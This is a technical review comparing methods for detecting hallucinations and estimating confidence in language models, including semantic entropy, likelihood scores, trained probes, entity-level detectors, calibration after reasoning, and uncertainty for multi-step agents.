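
Phillips and colleagues report a much larger lead for semantic entropy over likelihood than we would expect from the work of Aichberger and colleagues. They study selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its risk score is below a threshold. They tested Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B on questions from TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of medical exam questions converted from multiple choice to open questions.

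For each model and dataset, the experiments used 1,000 questions, with 70 per cent for training, 15 per cent for setting thresholds and 15 per cent for testing. A language model judged one answer per question, drawn at a temperature of 0.1. Semantic entropy was the discrete version, with ten samples and DeBERTa. The correctness probe read the hidden state just before the answer began, and a second probe predicted semantic entropy. Five-fold cross-validation on the training questions chose the layer for each probe. The NLL had no settings to tune except normalization, and the experiments tested only the normalized form.

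They then combined the correctness probe with each of the other scores, using a logistic regression with two inputs. These are AUROCs averaged over the four models:

| Score | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean NLL per token | 0.646 | 0.662 | 0.622 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| Correctness probe | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |
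| Correctness probe and NLL | 0.806 | 0.726 | 0.662 |
| Correctness probe and semantic entropy probe | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.662 |
| Correctness probe and semantic entropy | 0.839 | 0.744 | 0.691 |

Semantic entropy beat the NLL by 0.08 to 0.18 in the tests by Phillips and colleagues. They didn't test G-NLL, so this doesn't contradict the results for it, but normalization may not explain the whole gap. Even on full sentences, normalizing the greedy likelihood lowered its score by only about 0.07 in the tests by Aichberger and colleagues. If the NLL gained that much without normalization, semantic entropy would still be ahead on average, with the smallest margin on MedicalQA.

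Whether removing the length normalization would help probably depends on the model. On TriviaQA, Ou and colleagues found that the raw likelihood did much better than semantic entropy with Qwen3 4B, whereas Phillips and colleagues got only 0.632 for the mean NLL and 0.844 for semantic entropy. With Llama 3.2 3B, even the raw likelihood did badly, so removing the normalization might not have helped there. The two studies used different prompts, labels and versions of Qwen3, so the comparison is only suggestive. Phillips and colleagues already had the token probabilities, so they could have reported the sum as well as the mean without running the model again.

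### What the probe added

Semantic entropy gives a score of zero to every question on which all ten samples agree. With Qwen3 on TriviaQA, this group was large and included many wrong answers. The probe gave these answers a wide range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. The probe's AUROC was 0.888, against 0.844 for semantic entropy. The two methods' scores had only moderate rank correlations, between 0.34 and 0.54 across the four models, so combining them seems sensible.

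Adding the probe to semantic entropy improved the AUROC in 5 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, all three with Qwen3 and two with Gemma. On average, the AUROC rose by 0.013 on TriviaQA but fell by 0.016 on BioASQ and 0.011 on MedicalQA. Phillips and colleagues describe consistent improvements across all three datasets, which is true for the other two entropy-based scores but not for semantic entropy.

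The losses may come from training the combination's logistic regression on the same questions as the probe. A probe looks more accurate on its own training questions than on new ones, so the regression would give it too much weight. With Ministral on MedicalQA, the probe had an AUROC of 0.569 and semantic entropy had 0.772, but the combination got only 0.628. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call the bias mild. Fitting the regression on questions the probe had not seen would be an easy improvement.

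They also measure whether a system meets a target error rate. For each target $\alpha$ between 5 and 30 per cent, they pick the loosest threshold that meets it on the calibration questions, then measure the error rate $R(\alpha)$ among the test answers that the system gives. The target calibration error is the average gap:

$$\mathrm{TCE} = \mathrm{mean}_{\alpha}\,\bigl|R(\alpha) - \alpha\bigr|$$

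If the system's error rate were 16 per cent at a target of 10 per cent and 22 per cent at a target of 20 per cent, the gaps would be 0.06 and 0.02, and the TCE over those two targets would be 0.04.

Adding the probe to the NLL lowered this error from 0.187 to 0.070 for Ministral on BioASQ. But semantic entropy alone had an error of 0.071, and adding the probe to it lowered the error to 0.061. Averaged over the four models, adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered the TCE from 0.084 to 0.053 on TriviaQA, almost entirely because of Gemma. On BioASQ, it raised the TCE from 0.109 to 0.156.

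These figures are noisy, because the thresholds rest on only 150 questions. The metric is also hard to interpret when a system withholds everything, since Phillips and colleagues then use the model's overall error rate in place of $R(\alpha)$. With Gemma on MedicalQA, where only 17 per cent of answers were right, six of the seven scores had the same TCE of 0.657. They still seem right that, generally, a decent AUROC doesn't guarantee a system can meet a strict target.

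### Combining scores by statistical testing

Li and colleagues combine scores without training a classifier. They use a calibration set of questions that the model answers correctly, 1,000 by default. For a new question, each score $j$ gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration questions with a score at least as high:

$$q_j = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_{j,i} \ge t_j\}}{1 + n}$$

Here $t_j$ is the new question's score, $s_{j,i}$ is the score of calibration question $i$, and $n$ is the number of calibration questions. If only 4 of the 1,000 have a higher or equal score, the p-value is 0.005. The method sorts the $K$ p-values and flags the question if the $j$-th smallest is at most

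$$\frac{\alpha}{(1+\varepsilon)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}\right)} \cdot \frac{j}{K}$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms and $\varepsilon$ is a small margin for the limited size of the calibration set.

With five scores, $\alpha = 0.1$ and the margin ignored, the limits are about 0.009, 0.018, 0.026, 0.035 and 0.044. If a question has p-values of 0.020, 0.021, 0.025, 0.20 and 0.40, the first two are above their limits but the third is below its limit, so the method flags the question. The method can therefore flag a question because of three moderately unusual scores or one extremely unusual score. The guarantee on false alarms holds with high probability when the calibration set is large enough and the new questions resemble it.

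Across all models and datasets, the combination had an average AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.875 for the best single score, EigV, and 0.872 for a simple average of the scores. The gain over a single score was often much smaller. On TriviaQA with Llama 2 13B, the combination had 0.943 and a single score had 0.939. With Qwen3 4B on CoQA, the combination did worse than both EigV and lexical similarity because some of the entropies it includes failed on longer answers.

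The labels probably favour the detectors that measure agreement among samples. Li and colleagues label each question instead of a single answer, and in most tests a question counts as correct only if at least 18 of its 20 samples overlap enough with the reference. The detectors measure agreement among those same 20 samples. If 15 samples are right and 5 are wrong, the greedy answer is probably right, but the question is labelled a hallucination, and a consistency score that flags it is counted as correct.

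All the combined scores depend on the 20 samples, so the experiment can't show whether sampling adds anything to a likelihood. Phillips and colleagues come closer to testing this. With the probe included, replacing the mean NLL with semantic entropy raised the AUROC by 0.033 on TriviaQA, 0.018 on BioASQ and 0.030 on MedicalQA. So semantic entropy added something beyond a probe and a weak likelihood score, but much less than its lead over the NLL alone. A better test would add semantic entropy to G-NLL and answer length, with the same labels for each combination.

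*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) takes a step towards such a test by combining semantic entropy with the token probabilities of the samples it already uses, which requires no further generation. One version switches between the two signals according to how many meaning groups the samples form. This is sensible because semantic entropy can't rank questions whose samples all fall into one group. But according to the paper, consistently confident errors remain difficult to identify.

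### What access each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | No |
| Discrete semantic entropy and other text-based consistency scores | Text of several samples | No |
| G-NLL and perplexity | Probabilities of the chosen tokens | No |
| P(True) | Probability of "True", or repeated queries | No |
| Semantic entropy weighted by likelihood | Text and likelihoods of several samples | No |
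| Correctness probes | Hidden states | Yes |
| Semantic entropy probes | Hidden states, and samples for training | No |

Li and colleagues call a model grey-box if it gives access to output likelihoods and black-box if it returns only text. The difference matters more for G-NLL than for most competing methods. Sampling methods can count answers when likelihoods are unavailable, but the only way to estimate G-NLL from text alone is to draw many samples and count how often the same wording recurs, which removes the saving in compute.

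Commercial APIs differ in whether they return token probabilities. Kumaran (2026) and Duan and colleagues (2026) both used token probabilities from GPT-4o. Dai and Wang used only stated confidence for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which leaves open whether those APIs also offered probabilities. Providers can change this from one model to the next, so anyone planning to use G-NLL has to check the documentation for the exact model. If a model returns only text, the choice is between stated confidence and a consistency score.

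## Whether short-answer results carry over to long text, reasoning and agents

Most of the comparisons so far use questions with one short answer. People also use language models to write long reports, solve problems that take thousands of tokens of reasoning, and act as agents that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser. A detector that works on short answers may not work on any of these.

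### Why one score is not enough for a paragraph

A paragraph usually mixes true and false claims, so a single label of right or wrong is not very informative. Suppose a biography makes 25 claims, each with a 97 per cent chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the biography has about a 47 per cent chance of containing no errors. Even from a perfectly calibrated score for the whole text, the reader would learn only that there is probably an error somewhere.

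Sequence likelihood can also be affected more by phrasing than by an invented fact, because most tokens in a long text state no fact. Suppose a 300-token biography has ten tokens that state facts, each with probability 0.8, and 290 others, each with probability 0.97. Its NLL is 11.1. If the model invents one of the facts and gives that token a probability of 0.1, the NLL rises by 2.1. If instead the phrasing is slightly less predictable and the 290 other tokens each have probability 0.96, the NLL rises by 3.0. Dividing by length doesn't help, because it shrinks both changes by the same factor.

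### Scoring claims, entities or tokens

Long text can be scored in smaller pieces. Claim-level checkers such as FActScore and SAFE split a text into single claims, search for evidence on each one, and judge the claim against it. They don't measure the model's uncertainty, and they are slow. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) points out that one sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches and language model calls. Splitting also rewrites the text, so a claim no longer corresponds to particular tokens.

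Uncertainty scores can work on claims too, as claim-conditioned probability (CCP) did on biographies in the LM-Polygraph benchmark.

Names, dates, places and citations are short and have exact boundaries in the text, so a detector can flag one as soon as the model has written it. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) labels 18,785 entities in 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5. Scores based on individual token probabilities flagged too many of these entities as hallucinated. Scores that take context into account did better, but still not well.

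We would expect likelihood to be a weaker sign of error in running text than in short answers. After "She later moved to", a model may give "Lyon" a low probability because the sentence could have named a neighbourhood, a country or a new employer, even if the claim is true and the model's confidence in it is high. In a short answer, the question has already fixed what kind of fact comes next, so a low probability is much better evidence of an error.

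### Training a detector on invented entities

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to score every token as the model writes. This requires labels for individual tokens, which they produced in three steps:

1. They collected prompts that call for many specific facts. These came from an existing set called LongFact and a new set, LongFact++, which is ten times larger and covers specialist topics, biographies, citations and legal cases.
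2. The model under test wrote long answers to these prompts.
3. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, picked out the entities in each answer and marked them as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The last two both counted as hallucinated.

The probe reads the hidden state at a layer near the end of the model and gives each token $i$ a probability $p_i$ of belonging to an invented entity. A long entity often has only one wrong token, such as the last digits of a year. The training loss therefore has two parts:

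$$(1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\ell(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega\sum_{s} \ell\bigl(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\bigr)$$

Here $\ell$ is the logistic loss, $y_i$ is the label of a token, $y_s$ is the label of an entity $s$, and $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for all others. The first part of the loss trains the probe on every token, and the second uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the loss gradually shifts toward the second part. At test time, an entity's score is also the highest score of its tokens.

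They trained two versions of the probe on about 25,000 answers from five models. One is an ordinary linear probe. The other also trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), small additions to the model's weights, so it changes the model.

### Probes against token scores

The baselines need no training. Token entropy measures the spread of the model's distribution over the next token, and each entity gets the highest value among its tokens. Token perplexity is one divided by the token's probability. Each entity again gets its highest value, so this baseline ranks entities by their least likely token. For semantic entropy, the researchers cut the text just before the entity, sampled ten continuations and had GPT-4.1 group them by meaning.

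These are the AUROCs on two instruction-tuned Llama models. LongFact and HealthBench (medical questions) have long answers, and the probes did not train on HealthBench or MATH:

| Dataset and model | Token perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| LongFact, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
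| HealthBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| MATH, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On long text, the simple token scores did about as well as semantic entropy. Across six comparisons, including LongFact++, token entropy had the higher AUROC in five and was 0.002 behind in the sixth. It takes almost no extra computation, whereas semantic entropy needs ten continuations for every entity. The adapted semantic entropy can also be high when the model is making no mistake. For example, ten continuations of "She later taught at" may name several places where she did teach.

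Both kinds of score did much worse than the probes, and the linear probe beat the better token score by 0.09 to 0.23. Part of this gap is because the probes had labels and the baselines didn't. The gap was not the same on short answers, and token entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA with the 8-billion-parameter model. The TriviaQA scores are unusually high because the researchers removed borderline cases, keeping only questions that the model answered correctly in all five samples or in none.

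The token-level scores are not sequence likelihoods. The summed NLL of the tokens in each entity would be a closer equivalent, but Obeso and colleagues didn't report it.

They also asked each model whether a sentence from its own answer contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA and 0.58 to 0.68 on long text, and the larger model did better. Fine-tuning the models to answer this question helped only a little, so poor prompting is probably not the main reason for the lower scores on long text.

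### How far to trust the labels

A person who checked 50 of Claude's labels with a search engine agreed with 84 per cent of them. In a second test, the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the correct entities. It gave the right label to every planted error it marked, so the errors it missed would be absent from the evaluation.

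With these rates, the earlier formula for random labelling errors gives a perfect detector a measured AUROC of 0.93 if half of the labelled entities were really false, and 0.87 if 30 per cent were. The LoRA probe scored 0.90 on LongFact with the 70-billion-parameter model. So unless at least about 40 per cent of the entities were false, the probe probably reproduced some of the labeller's mistakes. It could have learned them from its training labels, which came from the same system. That system's prompt instructed Claude to mark obscure claims as unverifiable when in doubt, and a probe could learn to flag obscurity. The error rates on real answers may differ from those on planted errors, so this is a reason for caution, not proof.

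The probes also work almost as well on text written by other models, with AUROC usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. This suggests that they mostly detect whether a text is plausible and depend little on the uncertainty of the model that wrote it. They are therefore useful for checking the output of closed models, but this requires running a second model over the text.

Linear probes transferred less well from short answers to long text than from long text to short answers. When tested on long text, probes trained only on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long-form text. In the other direction, the gap was under 0.05. A good result on short answers is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on reports.

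Even the best probe is hard to use as a filter. On SimpleQA, Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama 3.3 70B whenever the probe's score for a token passed 0.5. The accuracy of the answers the model gave rose from 28 to 50 per cent, but the share of questions it attempted fell from 76 to 19 per cent. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 55 to 9 per cent and right answers from 21 to 10 per cent. The LoRA version of the probe can also make the model less accurate. When it was trained without a penalty for changing the model's outputs, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 71 to 63 per cent. A suitable penalty restored the accuracy with almost no loss in the probe's AUROC.

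Labeling only entities misses an important class of error. A sentence can name a real scientist and a real academy but wrongly state that the academy elected the scientist in 1946. Claude sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, but the method mainly targets invented names and numbers.

### Long answers to science questions

Scientific answers add another difficulty, because each step depends on the ones before it. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses to science questions from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. These included Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, the two gpt-oss models, Qwen3 30B with and without reasoning, and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from eight sets, ranging from school science to the graduate-level GPQA, where responses averaged 2,403 tokens.

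They took 250 questions from each set and sampled ten responses to each prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the model judged each of the four options in a separate prompt, reasoning at length before it decided whether that option was correct. They then compared four confidence scores on the same responses:

| Score | What happened |
|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | Most models gave a few high numbers, which had no relation to accuracy in instruction-tuned models |
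| P(True) | Many models gave nearly every response a probability close to 1 |
| CCP | The product over all tokens fell to almost zero, whether the response was right or wrong |
| Agreement between answers | Higher agreement went with higher accuracy across models and datasets |

Agreement is the share of the other nine responses that reached the same verdict. If eight of ten responses accept an option, each of the eight scores 7/9 (0.78) and each of the two that reject it scores 1/9 (0.11). Because only two verdicts are possible, the low scores largely mirror the high ones, so the range of well-calibrated scores is less impressive than it looks. The result also held on arithmetic questions with open numerical answers, where the scores don't mirror each other in this way.

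Verbalized confidence did somewhat better in reasoning models, mainly in gpt-oss on the hardest questions. It still failed overall, which seems to conflict with Dai and Wang's good results for GPT-5.2, but the models, prompts and metrics all differ.

The benchmark gives strong evidence about calibration but much weaker evidence about ranking. Müller and colleagues plot AUROCs but deliberately don't use them to judge the methods. They excluded perplexity, token entropy and other scores that aren't on a scale from 0 to 1, as well as semantic entropy, partly because of the compute it requires. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether agreement does better than any of these scores.

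Müller and colleagues go further and argue that recalibration can't fix scores that have collapsed towards 1, because the information is gone. That is true if the scores are constant, but a model that gives right answers 0.9999 and wrong ones 0.99 still ranks them perfectly, even though a calibration plot puts both in the same bin. In Kumaran's multiple-choice tests, the probability of the chosen option separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance, though those models answered without reasoning. Collapsed probabilities may therefore still be useful for detection, and measuring their AUROC would test this.

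### Why token probabilities fail after reasoning

In a separate experiment, Müller and colleagues had up to 20 models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and used the letter's probability as the model's confidence. Calibration was worse on questions that take several steps to answer than on factual recall. Instruction tuning usually pushed nearly all the probability onto one letter, though not in Mistral's models.

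Reasoning before the letter can make this worse. Write $x$ for the question, $r$ for a chain of reasoning and $a$ for the final answer. The probability that the model gives an answer at all is a sum over every chain it might have written:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid r, x)$$

The probability of the final letter, $p(a \mid r, x)$, is conditional on the one chain of reasoning that the model wrote. If that chain ends with "so the mass must be 4 kg, which is option B", the letter B follows almost automatically. Suppose six of ten chains conclude B, four conclude C, and the final letter has a probability of 0.99 in each. Confidence measured from the final letter is then 99 per cent in every case, although only 60 per cent of the chains agree on B. The final letter's probability does not reflect the model's uncertainty, which was in the choice of chain.

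Using the likelihood of the whole chain doesn't solve the problem, because it mostly ranks responses by length and wording. A 1,000-token response with an average token probability of 0.99 has a likelihood of about 0.00004. Values this small can still be ranked, but a longer response will usually rank lower whether or not it is correct. Normalizing by length gives a value close to 1 for nearly every chain, because most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict from the ones before.

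Müller and colleagues found that reasoning models differ in how far their answer probabilities collapse onto one option. gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early, and their probabilities collapsed. The DeepSeek-R1 distillations and Qwen3 weighed several options while reasoning, and their final probabilities stayed more spread out and better calibrated. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but they couldn't test it because the companies don't publish their training details.

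### Counting the tokens on which two models disagree

Agreement between sampled answers still works when a model reasons first, but sampling ten chains of several thousand tokens takes a lot of compute. *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that needs only one chain. It builds on an earlier method that picks out the tokens most relevant to the answer and multiplies their probabilities. Replacing those probabilities with a constant usually improved calibration, so the useful information seemed to be the number of selected tokens rather than their probabilities.

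Their own method runs a second, smaller model over the finished chain. At each token, it compares the two models' distributions over the next token with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. A token counts as divergent if this value passes a threshold, which they set for each model family with 100 training problems. If $m$ tokens are divergent, the confidence is

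$$0.95 - 0.09\,m \quad \text{for } m < 10, \qquad 0.05 \quad \text{for } m \ge 10$$

so a chain with three divergent tokens gets 0.68. A second version raises the average token probability of the chain to the power $m + 4$. With an average of 0.93 and three divergent tokens, it gives $0.93^7$, or 0.60.

They tested eight open models on four sets of mathematics problems. These are AUROCs averaged over the problem sets and over the models in each family:

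| Score | Qwen2.5, three models | Qwen3, three models | Gemma 3, two models | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized likelihood | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Count of divergent tokens | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Count with average token probability | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Trained reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

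The count alone ranks answers about as well as the normalized likelihood. Combining it with token probabilities raises the AUROC by 0.07, a useful gain for one extra pass through a small model. The performance of stated confidence depends heavily on the model. Its AUROC averaged 0.88 with Gemma 3 27B, beating the new method, but 0.61 with Qwen3 8B. The reward model, trained to grade steps of mathematical reasoning, ranked answers far better than any of these and was the strongest detector in the test for mathematics, but training it requires a large amount of graded reasoning.

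The baselines again omit raw likelihood, and the main comparison also omits chain length. Length is especially important here because a longer chain gives the two models more chances to disagree. Each contest problem also contributed up to 64 answers, so any score that identifies hard problems can do well even if it doesn't separate correct from incorrect answers to the same problem.

Li and colleagues put more weight on calibration, where the gap looks much larger. The expected calibration error averaged 0.13 for both of their scores, compared with 0.39 for normalized likelihood and 0.35 for stated confidence. But they measured it on sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, where a constant score of 50 per cent would look perfectly calibrated. The larger errors therefore mostly show that the other two scores sit close to 1. The models' real accuracy ranged from 9 to 89 per cent,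 so these figures don't show how well calibrated any of the scores would be in use.

When a model returns only text, the method instead compares two small outside models on the chain. In this setting, stated confidence ranked DeepSeek-V3.2's answers much better than the new scores did. Its average AUROC over four sets of contest problems was 0.84, against 0.67 for the count and 0.73 for the version with token probabilities on the same chains. Adjusting the stated confidence by the count left its ranking almost unchanged.

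However, asking for confidence lowered accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 57.5 per cent of the problems with an ordinary prompt, 51.5 per cent when the same prompt also asked for a probability, and 44.9 per cent when it had to give two candidate answers with probabilities. Asking for the probability in a second turn, after the model has answered, would avoid this loss.

### Agents that act over many steps

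Unlike a question-answering system, an agent can choose the wrong tool, misread a web page or act on an outdated document, and each later step builds on the result. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature and finds that nearly all uncertainty methods assume a single question and answer. It also stresses that some of an agent's uncertainty comes from its tools and surroundings. For example, a search engine may return a wrong page, and inspecting the model's own probabilities can't reveal that.

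An agent is calibrated at the step level if its confidence in each step matches how often such steps are right, and at the trajectory (whole-run) level if its confidence in finishing the task matches how often it finishes. Lin and colleagues show that step-level calibration doesn't imply trajectory-level calibration.

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, states 95 per cent confidence in each, and is right 95 per cent of the time on each. If its errors are independent, it gets all 20 steps right in 36 per cent of runs. If the errors always occur together, so that each run is either entirely right or entirely wrong, it gets all 20 right in 95 per cent of runs. The agent's confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases, but we can't use it to calculate the chance of success without knowing how the errors are related. Real errors are somewhere in between, since a step that relies on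 an earlier mistake will often be wrong too, so multiplying the stated confidences gives a poor estimate in general.

A confidence score at the end of the run also comes too late to prevent harm. Lin and colleagues argue that a system needs an estimate during the run, and that the most useful thing to estimate is whether stepping in now would change the outcome. Pausing an agent helps a great deal when it is about to delete the wrong files, but little when it is likely to fail whatever anyone does.

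One study recorded runs of up to 50 steps from four models and computed calibration error at several checkpoints along each run. The agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that uses only the step number. This is a poor result for stated confidence, because the step number carries no information about what the agent has done, and it agrees with the weak results on long text. The result concerns calibration rather than ranking, and it doesn't show how well token likelihood would do.

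Averaging over all checkpoints also hid overconfidence late in the runs, which Lin and colleagues found only after they separated the checkpoints. For example, an agent might state 70 per cent confidence at both step 5 and step 45, when 80 per cent of the runs at step 5 go on to succeed but only 60 per cent of those at step 45 do. With equal numbers of runs at both steps, the average success rate is 70 per cent and the agent appears perfectly calibrated. Anyone who sets a confidence threshold for an agent should therefore check it separately for short and long runs.
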